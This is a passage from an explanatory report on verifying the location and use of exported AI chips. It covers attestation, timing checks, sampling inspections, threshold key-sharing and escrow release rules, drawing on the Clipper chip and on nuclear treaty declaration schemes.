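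Something similar has allegedly happened with physical servers. *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions* (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026) reported the indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker. Prosecutors alleged that the men sent servers to China and staged thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's compliance inspectors. Surveillance video reportedly showed workers using hair dryers to remove labels from the real machines and putting them on the dummies. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty, while the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, denies the charges. If the allegations are true, moving the labels, like reusing a LEAF, attached a genuine identifier to the wrong thing.

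### What a signed attestation proves

Signed attestation, which Fleet Intelligence already performs on Nvidia's newer chips, makes a false identity much harder to produce. In a location check, the chip would also sign the landmark server's random number. The signature is hundreds of bits long, so guessing it is hopeless, and an old reply would fail because the random number changes every time. To prevent the kind of reuse that Frankel and Yung demonstrated, the signature on a stored record should also cover the chip's identifier, the time and the result, so that nobody can attach the record to another chip or another day.

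A valid reply shows that something with that chip's secret key answered just now and reported approved firmware. It does not show where the chip is, who owns it, whose job it is running or whether the rest of the telemetry is accurate. In NVIDIA's description, the signature covers measurements taken from the GPU, while the program that sends the telemetry runs on the operator's server. An operator could presumably alter that program and report false utilisation from a genuine chip. Unless the chip signs a reading, an escrow holder should treat it as the operator's statement.

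All this assumes that the secret key stays inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer in Malaysia and answer every challenge from there. Researchers keep finding weaknesses in the trusted hardware that protects such keys, and Ansari sees a substantial but narrowing gap between today's commercial attestation and attestation that could withstand a government with physical access to the chips.

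### What a timing check proves

The maximum possible distance between a chip and the landmark server depends on how the chip's signed reply travels. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip, or 5 milliseconds each way, puts the chip within 5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres of the server. An operator can make a chip seem further away by adding delay.

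The 1,000-kilometre limit holds only for ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel at nearly the full speed of light, so an evader with a good radio link could be up to 5 × 300 = 1,500 kilometres away. A system can narrow the area by assuming normal internet delays, but this makes it easier to fool. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns that an evader could use unusually fast lines to make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

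How much this matters for the Singapore company in the earlier example depends on the site. Southern China is well over 1,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark there would rule out China even on the cautious assumption that the evader might have a radio link. But the southern tip of China's Yunnan province is only about 800 kilometres from Bangkok. A chip in Thailand would have to answer a Bangkok landmark in under 8 milliseconds to rule out China, or in about 5 on the cautious assumption. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also says that sites near such borders may need unusually high accuracy.

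Satellite positioning would be more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

The landmarks must be trustworthy too, since anyone who controls one can report any delay. Avellar and Grunewald say that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a timing check that uses its own servers. If Nvidia ran every landmark, an outside auditor would have to trust the company's measurements. Adding some independent landmarks would fix this cheaply.

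Estimates of the cost and timetable differ. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, well above the total that Ansari took from the same underlying study. They think a system could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years, with relatively low precision. A rudimentary version has already worked on the H100, but Nvidia's version will reportedly start with Blackwell. The company in the example has 8,000 older Hopper chips in Thailand, its site closest to China, so that site might be the last to get a timing check.

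### Silent chips and remote users

A chip can respond to a timing check only when it is installed, switched on and connected to a network. A chip in a warehouse can't respond, and neither can a smuggled chip whose new owner blocks the messages. Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit, before the chips reach the data centre that supposedly ordered them, so those chips may never respond to a check at all.

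A system that examines only the reports it receives will miss chips that never report. The escrow holders need a list of chips that should be reporting, compiled from sales records rather than by the operator, and a deadline for each new chip's first report. A missed deadline doesn't prove smuggling, because chips break and construction runs late, but it lets the holders identify which chips someone should look for. Clipper's escrow agents could never identify the devices that sent false Law Enforcement Access Fields (LEAFs).

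Neither attestation nor timing checks can detect remote use, so the evidence has to come from customer records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing capacity a cloud company provides to each customer. Over 90 days, the 12,000 Malaysian chips can supply 25.9 million chip-hours. If telemetry showed 23 million chip-hours of use but the company had invoiced for only 18 million, it would have to explain the other 5 million, equivalent to about 2,300 chips running for the full 90 days. This could reveal an undeclared customer, but ownership checks would still be needed to catch a declared customer lying about its owners.

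### Testing records before anyone needs them

The holders can find worthless records early by opening a few at random. If 1 per cent of an operator's encrypted records were worthless, opening 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The Singapore company produces 7.3 million location checks a year, so the test would expose only about 1 in 24,000 of them. The same test works for commitments if the operator has to produce the records behind a random selection.

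Clipper could not easily have included random tests, because they would have meant intercepting the calls of people nobody suspected. A chip operator, however, can agree to random tests when it joins the scheme. These tests would miss a well-made false record, because it would open perfectly, so somebody also has to compare a sample of records with the actual chips.

Suppose 200 of the company's 20,000 chips are missing. Inspectors choose serial numbers at random from the registry and ask to see those chips. They must not choose from the racks, where a missing chip can never come up. The chance that every chip in a sample of *n* is present is

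(19,800 / 20,000) × (19,799 / 19,999) × … for *n* terms,

and subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of finding at least one missing chip:

| Chips checked | Chance of finding at least one missing |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.5% |
| 300 | 95.2% |
| 500 | 99.4% |

A tip improves the inspectors' odds of detecting a theft. If they suspect the Thai site and all the missing chips came from there, checking 120 of its 8,000 chips gives them about a 95 per cent chance. Smaller thefts are much harder to detect. If only 20 chips are missing, checking 300 chips from across the company has a 26 per cent chance of revealing the theft.

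These figures assume that inspectors can recognise a substitute. If they notice a dummy only half the time, a sample of 300 has about a 78 per cent chance of revealing that the 200 chips are missing, instead of 95 per cent. If they only read labels, and the operator has moved the labels to convincing dummies, even checking every item would not reveal the substitution. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors examine the labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works. For stronger proof, inspectors can request a signed attestation from a powered-on chip. They should also verify who is showing them round, because one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

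Visits are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald also consider live video tours, in which the auditor gives unexpected instructions to make it harder to show recorded or AI-generated footage. They also suggest asking the operator to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. They expect this to add little to normal maintenance, since one study found that a computing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its GPUs a year. At that rate, the Singapore company would replace 90 chips a year. A 95 per cent chance of detecting that 200 chips are missing would require it to send in about 300, more than three years' worth of normal replacements. These requests may therefore work better as an occasional surprise than as the main check.

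Cross-checks against other data cost less but are cruder. Sales and export records can show that a company bought 20,000 chips, which makes it harder for the company to leave some off its list. But these records cover past shipments rather than current stock, and smugglers can forge them. They also become less reliable each time a chip changes hands.

Electricity data can expose a large deception, because a hall full of dummy servers draws very little power, but it cannot reveal 200 missing chips. Removing them, at roughly 700 watts each, would cut the Thai site's 5.6 megawatts of chip power by 140 kilowatts, or 2.5 per cent, and ordinary changes in workload could easily hide that. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training, so an unexpected reading is a reason to send inspectors rather than evidence of a violation.

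## Dividing custody among several holders

Checks and inspections can make chip records more reliable, which also makes them more valuable to a thief. The key holders might also read or leak records without permission, lose their share of the key or refuse to use it. Splitting the key among several holders makes unauthorized reading less likely, but it can also increase the chance that an authorized investigator cannot read the records.

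### Splitting a key so that some shares can go missing

Clipper split each unit key into two components with XOR, so one component alone revealed nothing about the key and the police needed both. The method works with any number of components, but each extra holder is another who could lose or withhold one.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, found a way to recover a secret even when some shares are missing. He started from a textbook puzzle in which any six of eleven scientists, but no five, should be able to open a cabinet. This would take 462 padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. In Shamir's threshold scheme, each scientist carries one number. Any *t* of the *n* holders can recover the secret together, and fewer than *t* learn nothing about it.

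The scheme works because two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and so on. The dealer (whoever splits the key) picks a random curve whose value at *x* = 0 is the key and gives each holder a different point on the curve. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number.

Suppose the key is 20, the prime is 31, and any three of five holders should be able to recover the key. The dealer picks two random numbers, say 11 and 6, and computes

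q(x) = 20 + 11x + 6x² (mod 31)

| Holder | Value before division | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37 | 6 |
| 2 | 66 | 4 |
| 3 | 107 | 14 |
| 4 | 160 | 5 |
| 5 | 225 | 8 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the key by computing 3 × 6 − 3 × 4 + 14 = 20. Holders 2, 3 and 4 use different multipliers and get 6 × 4 − 8 × 14 + 3 × 5 = −73. Adding 31 three times gives 20 again. If only holders 1 and 2 cooperate, they can work out that the key is 6 more than holder 3's share. But that share could be any number from 0 to 30, so the key could also be any of those numbers. A real scheme works the same way with a prime larger than the key.

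Threshold schemes are in practical use. *Secret Sharing*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of the root key for DNSSEC, the system that protects the internet's address directory from forgery. Any five of seven key-holders can reconstruct the key. *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* (Denning, 1997) lists RSA Secure, a commercial file-encryption program that let a company split its master key among up to eight trustees.

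### Shares that the holders can check

Shamir's scheme assumes an honest dealer. A dishonest one could hand out five random numbers, and nobody would notice until the holders tried to use them. In Clipper, the government generated the keys, so it could be sure the components were valid, but users had to trust the government. In *Fair Public-Key Cryptosystems*, Micali (1993) proposed that users choose their own keys and prove to each trustee that its share is valid.

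The proof raises a number, called the base, to a power and takes the remainder after division by a prime. This is easy to compute, but nobody knows an efficient way to reverse it when the prime is very large. In a small example, the prime is 23 and the base is 5. An operator chooses the shares 3, 7 and 9, which add up to its private key, 19. Its public key is 7, the remainder when 5¹⁹ is divided by 23.

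| Holder | Secret share | Published check value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 5³ → 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 5⁷ → 17 |
| 3 | 9 | 5⁹ → 11 |

Each holder computes the check value from its own share and signs it if it matches the published one. If the operator had sent holder 2 8 instead of 7, that holder would have got 16 and refused to sign. Anyone can then multiply the three check values to get 10 × 17 × 11 = 1,870, which leaves a remainder of 7. This matches the public key, so the shares must add up to the private key, though no holder has seen it.

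Micali also described a version in which any three of five trustees can recover the key. The user splits the key afresh for each of the ten possible groups of three, which makes 30 shares, six for each trustee. The US government licensed the technology, according to *Failsafe Key Escrow* (Kilian and Leighton, 1994). But Kilian and Leighton worried that users who chose their own keys could hide a second, "shadow" key inside the escrowed one and encrypt with that, so they wanted the user and the escrow agents to generate the key together. Similarly, valid shares don't prove that a chip operator encrypts its records with the escrowed key, so the holders would still need to open some records at random.

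Another part of Micali's design would spare the Singapore company the choice between one key per site per day, which opens too many records, and one key per chip per day, which means storing millions of keys. It generates a key for each chip and day from a few stored values:

1. For each chip, the operator gives each of three holders a different secret seed.
2. A one-way function turns the seed into two new values, turns each of those into two more, and continues until there is one value for every day.
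3. The operator combines the day's three values, one from each holder's seed, to make the chip's key for that day.

Anyone who has a value can compute those below it in the tree but not the others. A tree with room for 512 days covers a year, and five values from each holder can generate a chip's keys for all 31 days of March. To release the March records of 500 chips, each holder would send 2,500 values, which would open exactly the 15,500 relevant checks. However, all three holders must take part, and they cannot check the seeds in advance. Micali thought the trustees should release a user's main private key if the seeds turned out to be false, but that might come too late against a smuggler.

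Trustees might also warn the suspect. To prevent this, Micali proposed that a judge disguise each request so that the trustees could answer it without learning whose key they were helping to recover. Applied to chip records, this would stop a holder from tipping off an operator, but also from checking whether the request was justified. Since many requests for chip records need no secrecy, the drawback would usually outweigh the benefit.

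### Making each recovery costly

A threshold scheme offers no protection if enough holders cooperate to abuse it. In *Encapsulated Key Escrow*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1996) worried that an untrustworthy government could replace a trustworthy one and recover everybody's keys at once. Shamir had suggested partial key escrow the year before as a defence against this. The user would have a 256-bit key but escrow only 208 bits of it, and choose the other 48 at random for each file or conversation. Anyone who obtained the escrowed part would still have to search 2⁴⁸ possibilities, or about 281 trillion. Denning's catalogue gives an estimate of one minute for this search on special hardware.

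A minute per record hardly matters in one investigation but adds up in mass surveillance. If each of the Singapore company's location checks had its own 48 random bits, one such machine would take about 11 days to open the 15,500 from the Thai tip and about 14 years to open a full year's 7.3 million. But a thousand machines could open the full year's checks in five days, and computers have become much faster since 1995. A designer today would have to leave more bits out of escrow, and old records would still become easier to open every year. Nvidia and its large customers also own a lot of hardware that is good at this kind of search.

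At least one widely sold product, the international edition of the office program Lotus Notes, used a related idea. It encrypted data with 64-bit keys and attached 24 of the bits, encrypted so that only the US government could read them. The government then had to search only the remaining 40 bits, while anyone else had to search all 64. This made recovery slower but did not divide custody, because a single government key opened the 24 bits for every user.

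Bellare and Goldwasser pointed out that partial escrow could fail if the government could find the missing bits before it obtained the escrowed part. It could then do the slow computation in advance and recover keys in bulk as soon as it had the escrowed parts. They proposed putting the whole key in a "time capsule", an encoding that takes a set amount of computation to open, and splitting the capsule among the trustees. Nobody can start opening a capsule until enough trustees have combined their shares. The computation needed to open each capsule would be a nuisance for location checks, which BIS needs often, but the scheme could suit detailed workload records that it rarely needs.

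### Using a key without assembling it

In the schemes described so far, someone ends up with a complete key and could copy it. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each holder apply its share of the key to the encrypted data and send back only the result.

The three holders in the earlier example can show how it works. Suppose the operator wants to encrypt the number 15, which is the key to one record. It picks a random power, 6, and computes 5⁶ → 8 and 7⁶ → 4, where 7 is the holders' public key. It multiplies 15 by 4 to get 60, which leaves a remainder of 14, and stores the pair (8, 14). To open the record, each holder raises 8 to the power of its own share:

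- holder 1 gets 8³ → 6;
- holder 2 gets 8⁷ → 12;
- holder 3 gets 8⁹ → 9.

An investigator multiplies these to get 648, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23, then divides 14 by 4 in the same remainder arithmetic to get 15. The private key, 19, never appears in the calculation. The operator chose 19 in this toy version, but holders can also generate their shares together so that nobody ever knows the full key.

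The holders must take part in every decryption, so they can refuse one record while releasing another. Denning thought that involving them each time might be too slow for live telephone calls. Some electronic voting systems use threshold decryption so that no single official can read the ballots.

Often an investigator needs only an answer calculated from the records, not the records themselves. For example, a regulator might want to know the total chip-hours rented by a customer who uses several cloud companies to keep each job small. Suppose three companies have rented the customer 410,000, 275,000 and 630,000 chip-hours. Each company splits its figure, in thousands, into three random numbers that add up to that figure after discarding any multiple of 10,000, and sends one number to each holder.

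| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 | True figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A | 7,312 | 1,905 | 1,193 | 410 |
| Company B | 4,068 | 8,841 | 7,366 | 275 |
| Company C | 2,590 | 3,377 | 4,663 | 630 |
| Column total | 3,970 | 4,123 | 3,222 | 1,315 |

The holders publish only their column totals, which add up to 1,315,000 chip-hours. Neither the regulator nor any one holder learns what an individual company supplied. This is a simple case of joint computation, also known as secure multiparty computation. More complicated questions require much more work, and in 1993 Micali considered the general method possible "more in theory than in practice". It has since become practical for some tasks, and in 2008 Danish sugar-beet growers used it to trade production contracts without revealing their bids.

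Joint computation doesn't detect false figures, and a series of harmless answers can reveal a secret. If the regulator asked for the total with company C and then without it, it could subtract one from the other to get C's figure. The holders therefore have to keep track of which questions they have answered.

| Method | Main protection | Main weakness | Practical use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-part XOR | One dishonest holder | Losing either part loses the key | Clipper |
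| Threshold scheme | Several dishonest or missing holders | Trusts the dealer | Routine |
| Verifiable shares | Dishonest dealer | User may encrypt with another key | The US government licensed Micali's version |
| Partial key escrow | Sudden mass recovery | Faster computers | Lotus Notes used a related method |
| Threshold decryption | Copying of the assembled key | Holders must act every time | Some electronic voting |
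| Joint computation | Release of the underlying records | Cost, false inputs and revealing questions | Selected tasks |

### Two of two against three of five

The number of holders and the threshold strongly affect both exposure and loss. Suppose that in a given year a thief or insider has a 5 per cent chance of compromising each holder's share, and each holder has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable when an investigator needs it. Suppose the holders' risks are also independent.

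With two holders who must both take part, a thief needs both shares, so exposure is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. But one missing holder is enough to prevent recovery, so loss is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. With five holders and a threshold of three, at least three must fail. The chance of this is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12 per cent,

and it is the same for exposure and loss. Three-of-five halves the exposure and makes loss about 84 times less likely.

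Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that a common cause compromises every holder at once, such as a flaw in software they all use or an order they must all obey. The equivalent for loss would be an event that made all the holders unavailable.

| Scheme | Exposure, independent | Loss, independent | Exposure with common cause | Loss with common cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One holder | 5% | 5% | 5.95% | 5.95% |
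| Two of two | 0.25% | 9.75% | 1.25% | 10.65% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% | 1.11% | 1.11% |
| Five of nine | 0.003% | 0.003% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

The common cause now accounts for about 90 per cent of the exposure in the three-of-five scheme. Moving to nine holders cuts the independent risk by a factor of 35 but barely changes the total. Once there are five holders, making them less alike helps more than adding a sixth. In the two-of-two scheme, by contrast, loss is mostly due to ordinary failures at one holder or the other.

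A thief can also collect shares over time. If the holders keep the same shares for five years, each has about a 23 per cent chance of being compromised in that period. The chance that a thief gets at least three of five shares is then 8 per cent, which is higher than the 5.1 per cent chance of getting both shares in a two-of-two scheme. Shamir's remedy was to replace the shares regularly by drawing a new curve through the same key, since shares from different curves cannot be combined to recover it. If the holders did this every year and destroyed the old shares, the five-year exposure for three-of-five would fall to about 0.6 per cent, leaving aside causes that could compromise several holders at once.

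### Before the split and after the join

Clipper's two escrow agents could fail together because one president could give orders to both. Their officers also followed the same procedures and relied on the same workstation. Adding three more executive agencies would have given the keys more protection against a burglar or a corrupt clerk, but little against a government that decided to break its own rules.

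Splitting a unit key between two agents also did not protect it while it was whole. Micali noticed from an early outline of the system that if the agents sent their numbers to a chip factory, the factory would know every key, which defeated the purpose of having agents. He suggested that one agent insert its number into the chip and ship the chip to the other agent, which would add its own, so that only the chip would combine them. This would have been slower than programming 120 chips an hour in a vault, but it would have prevented anyone from stealing keys from the workstation.

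Chip records have the same weak point whenever the vendor sees them first. If Nvidia split its Fleet Intelligence archive among five holders, it could already have read, copied or altered everything in it. The split would restrict only the other holders and anyone who broke into the archive.

Encryption at the source could restrict Nvidia too. The program on the operator's server would encrypt each record with the holders' public key before sending it, so Nvidia would store records it could not read. But the maintenance service requires Nvidia to read the telemetry. An operator might reasonably let Nvidia read temperatures and error counts while encrypting customer records and location results for the holders.

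Even then, a later update to Nvidia's program could send a readable copy somewhere else. Location is harder to hide, because whoever runs the landmark servers learns how quickly each chip replied. If Nvidia ran them all, it would know roughly where every chip was, whatever happened to the stored result. Different organisations could each run some of the servers, so that no single organisation could narrow down a chip's position very far.

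Threshold decryption limits an investigator to the records the holders agreed to open. Once those records are decrypted, nobody can take them back, because the investigator can keep copies.

### Choosing the holders

Micali suggested federal judges as trustees, or a mix of the government, Congress, the judiciary and a civil rights group. He called the corruption of all five judges an "absolutely remote" possibility. That judgment is fair if someone must bribe them one by one, but less so if a single law or court ruling binds them all. He conceded that in a totalitarian state all the trustees might routinely conspire.

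Independence makes unauthorised reading harder. A holder's motives also affect whether it will help when it should.

| Holders | Independence | Motives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two agencies of one government | Low; one order can reach both | Both may want the same investigation to succeed |
| Vendor and regulator | Moderate; separate staff and systems, but the regulator has power over the vendor | The vendor may fear what the records show; the regulator wants to read them |
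| Agency and court | Fairly high within one country | The court has little to gain from reading records, but foreign operators may doubt its neutrality |
| Rival states | High | Neither will readily help the other spy, but each may protect its own companies |

Nvidia and BIS could usefully check each other, because Nvidia would not want BIS to browse its customers' records and BIS would not want Nvidia to remove evidence of smuggling. In a two-of-two scheme, however, Nvidia could block an investigation of its own customer by refusing to use its share, unless the law let BIS demand it.

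Rival states are the holders best suited to preventing secret reading of the records, but they are also the most likely to block access by refusing requests. If the United States and China each held one of two required shares and independently refused 30 per cent of requests, 51 per cent of requests would fail. Having more holders than the number of shares required would reduce this risk. If each holder had a 20 per cent chance of refusing or being unavailable, a three-of-five scheme would fail 5.8 per cent of the time and a three-of-seven scheme 0.5 per cent. With the same 5 per cent risk of compromise per holder as before, the two extra holders would raise exposure from 0.12 to 0.38 per cent. That seems worthwhile if the main worry is obstruction.

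The number of organisations holding shares is a poor guide to how independent they are. Shamir showed that a company could give its president three shares in a scheme with a threshold of three, so that the president could sign cheques alone. A government that can command three of five holders can likewise meet that threshold alone, even if the holders are separate organisations.

Suppose five holders share the Singapore company's key, and any three of them can use it together. The holders are BIS, Nvidia, and regulators in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The United States could probably control two of them, which isn't enough to read the records or to block a request that the other three support. If an American court replaced the Thai regulator, the United States might control three, enough to read the records and block requests. The original list has a drawback for BIS, though, because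 the three Asian regulators could read the records without it or refuse all its requests. A holder in a country with no stake in the chips might be more acceptable to both sides than another agency from either.

### A sealed declaration

A scheme from arms control comes close to a sealed chip registry. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) considered how North Korea might declare its nuclear sites. The United States wanted a complete list at the start of negotiations, but North Korea had good reason to fear that the list would be used to choose targets if the talks collapsed.

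Under the proposed solution, North Korea would commit to the whole list of sites at once and reveal it gradually. North Korea would keep the data, and everyone else would get a single hash, perhaps 256 bits long. Although the scheme is called an "escrow", no outside body would hold the list or a key to it.

A Merkle tree lets the declaring state open one entry at a time. The state hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one value remains, which it publishes. To open an entry later, it reveals the entry and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the top. Anyone can then recompute the published value and confirm that the entry was in the tree when the value was published.

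Philippe and his co-authors laid a grid of 151,200 points over the country, about one for each square mile, and gave every point a place in the tree. Only 100 to 200 points would have a site. Each of the others would have a commitment to "nothing here", so the tree would not reveal how many sites there were. With 18 levels and 256-bit hashes, opening one point requires revealing its data and 576 bytes of hashes.

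Each entry can also be revealed in stages. North Korea could first disclose a site's location and type, and give the number of warheads and missiles only before an inspection. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove what it had committed to for that location. Inspection could wait if the site had been declared, but an undeclared site would lead to a special inspection immediately, which gives North Korea a reason to make the list complete.

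The scheme makes several assumptions:

- the hash function is secure, since a state that could find two lists with the same hash could switch between them;
- inspectors can visit sites to check that the list is true;
- weapons do not move between sites unnoticed, which satellites could help to monitor;
- the declaring state eventually opens the entries.

Hash functions sometimes fail. Researchers found a collision in SHA-1, an older standard, after years of warnings. Philippe and colleagues suggest letting each side choose a hash function and combining the two so that the result is secure as long as at least one of them is.

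For a chip registry, each place in the tree could correspond to a chip instead of a map reference. A tree with 20 levels would have room for a Commerce Department list of a million exported chips. Every day the Singapore company would publish one signed value that committed it to a record of which chips it held, at which site and for which customer. To check the tip about 500 Thai chips, BIS would ask the company to open those 500 places, which would take at most 320 kilobytes of hashes. BIS would learn nothing about the other 19,500. It could also ask about a stolen chip, and the company would have to show that it had recorded the chip as "not held". If inspectors then found that chip in the company's racks, they would have a false statement signed by the company.

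Each day's value could include a hash of the previous day's, as Philippe and colleagues propose, so the company could not rewrite its March records in September. Each value could also include a random number BIS published that morning, to prove that the company had not prepared the value in advance.

Chips are harder to declare than missile sites because they move often and satellite images can't show which servers are in a building. A smuggler's shell company, unlike a state such as North Korea, may also disappear within five years. An operator could therefore lodge an encrypted copy of the records, split the key among five holders, and put a hash of the copy in the tree. The holders would open the copy only if the operator disappeared or refused to cooperate.

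*Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) applied the idea to counts of warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) comes closer to what a registry needs. It proposes a "Warhead Passport" that tracks individual weapons by combining commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could in principle use such a proof to show that none of its chips was in China without saying where they were, though the proof would be only as reliable as the location data behind it.

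*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, proposes a scheme that needs no second party. A state could limit its missiles on its own initiative, publish a protected declaration, and let a public random-number generator choose which silos it shows to satellites as empty. A public random draw could also select chips for inspection, so neither the operator nor BIS could be accused of rigging the sample.

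### Proving what chips did without handing over the data

Researchers have also looked for ways to check workloads without revealing them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes hardware that could report how much computing power a training run used, or let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights. Holders have less to protect when a report discloses less.

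*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs its chips' work, lets a verifier confirm the log and then shows that too few chip-hours are left unconfirmed for a forbidden training run. The Singapore company's Malaysian site can supply 25.9 million chip-hours in 90 days. If a verifier confirmed 24.5 million of them, the remaining 1.4 million would be too few for another job as large as the one that used 10.8 million. To confirm the log, the verifier might rerun some of the work in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak it. The United States and China could find it as hard to agree on that data centre as on who should hold a key.

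Zero-knowledge proofs would not need a trusted building, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that in early 2025 they still required enormous extra computation and did not hide a model's architecture. The paper describes confidential computing as more promising. This runs the check inside a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. It needs much less computation, but everyone has to trust the processor's maker, which for many AI chips is Nvidia again.

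*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid that dependence. It proposes fingerprinting all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, as raw evidence for later checks on what the chips did. Rival governments could in principle use this evidence without agreeing on a processor they both trust. The method does not look for undeclared chips, so inspectors would need another way to find them.

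## Setting the rules for releasing records

Holders who share a key need rules for when to use it. On 4 February 1994, the Attorney General issued rules that left Clipper's escrow agents very little to decide.

### What Clipper's agents could check

The Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994) set separate rules for three kinds of wiretap. Federal police investigating crimes wiretapped under Title III of a 1968 crime act. State and local police did so under state wiretap laws, which 37 states had, according to Denning and Smid. Federal agencies gathering foreign intelligence did so under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978.

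| | Federal criminal | State and local | Foreign intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who made the request | Investigating agency, or the Attorney General or a delegate | Chief prosecutor of the state or locality | Agency taking part in the wiretap, or the Attorney General or a delegate |
| Who confirmed an agency's request | Federal prosecutor's office, afterwards | Nobody else | Justice Department's intelligence office, afterwards |
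| Justice Department check on how police used the key | Compulsory | Optional | Compulsory |
| Report of the release | Compulsory, to the federal courts' administrative office | Optional | Compulsory, to the intelligence committees in Congress |

To get a key, the requester sent both agents a certification. In it, the requester named the agency and the person responsible, stated that the wiretap was legally authorised and when that authority ended, and gave a docket number or some other way to identify the source of that authority. The requester also stated that the calls used escrowed encryption and gave the serial numbers of the chip and the decrypt processor.

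The agents did not receive the court order, so they could not tell whether a judge had signed one. They could check that the form was complete, that it came from a known agency and that the wiretap had not expired. The procedures did not require them to look up the docket number. Under the procedures, an agent that had the certification "shall release" its component. In federal cases a government lawyer had to confirm an agency's request in writing, but only "as soon thereafter as practicable", so the police could have received the key before the confirmation arrived.

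The procedures left a larger gap for emergencies. Police could sometimes begin a wiretap before a court approved it, and the certification required "necessary legal authorization" rather than a court order. The procedures did not specify how certification would work if the official who declared the emergency was also the one asking for the key.

### Rules without a law behind them

The Attorney General set the release rules by directive, without a statute. A later Attorney General could have changed them without telling the public, and a president could have ordered the change. The double-locked safes would not have protected the keys, because the officers who opened them would have been following lawful instructions.

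The public had no chance to comment on the rules either. Nineteen industry organisations and 213 individuals had complained to NIST that it had proposed the standard without explaining how the escrow would work. NIST replied that public comment on the release procedures was "unnecessary" because the Constitution and existing laws already protected privacy. Yet the US Congress did legislate on wiretapping that October. *Public Law 103-414* (1994) required telephone companies to be able to give the government call-identifying information under a court order or other lawful authorisation.

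Someone whose key the agents wrongly released had little remedy. All three sets of rules ended by stating that they created no rights for the people under surveillance, and that breaking them was not grounds for excluding evidence at trial. A victim could sue whoever carried out an illegal wiretap, but apparently not the escrow agents, even if they had been careless. Congressman George Brown introduced a bill in 1994 that would have let victims sue the government for wilful releases, but not negligent ones. It would also have let the president give keys to foreign governments without telling the chip's owner. Congress adjourned soon afterwards without passing it.

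The government mainly argued that a court had already approved the release of a key when it authorised the wiretap. Harris (1994), who headed the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Jo Ann Harris* that the escrow agents would release keys only for wiretaps the law already allowed. She said that prosecutors and senior officials reviewed each federal application before a judge saw it. The wiretap laws already let police decode what they intercepted, so releasing a key needed no further order. Emergency wiretaps also eventually needed a court's authorisation. The escrow agents would log every transaction, and the Justice Department would check that agencies followed the procedures.

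This is a good answer to the charge that escrow gave the police new powers, but a weaker one to the worry that someone might falsely claim to have a court order. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park et al., 2018) cites the 2016 arrest of a Brooklyn prosecutor who allegedly forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under Clipper's rules for state wiretaps, such a prosecutor would also have had to forge a certification from the district attorney. But the escrow agents would never have seen the judge's signature, so they could not have noticed that it was forged.

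Logs would have helped to catch that prosecutor eventually. Denning and Smid acknowledge that logs only reveal abuse after it happens, but consider them a strong deterrent. They are probably right about a lone officer, who has to leave a name and a docket number with two agencies. Their argument is less convincing when the order comes from senior officials, since the department that wrote the release rules would also have done the auditing.

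Harris relied on a judge having examined the case for a wiretap before anyone asked for a Clipper key. Chip records lack even that protection, because BIS might ask for them in an ordinary export audit without any judge involved. The release rules for chip records therefore have to require the review that wiretap law required for Clipper.

### Who may ask and who decides

The records are easier to protect if few agencies can request them. If only BIS can ask, the holders can learn who its authorised officers are and spot unusual requests. But police forces and safety regulators will also want the records, and may ask BIS to obtain them on their behalf. Each request should therefore name the agency that will use the information, and the holders should refuse requests for purposes outside the scheme.

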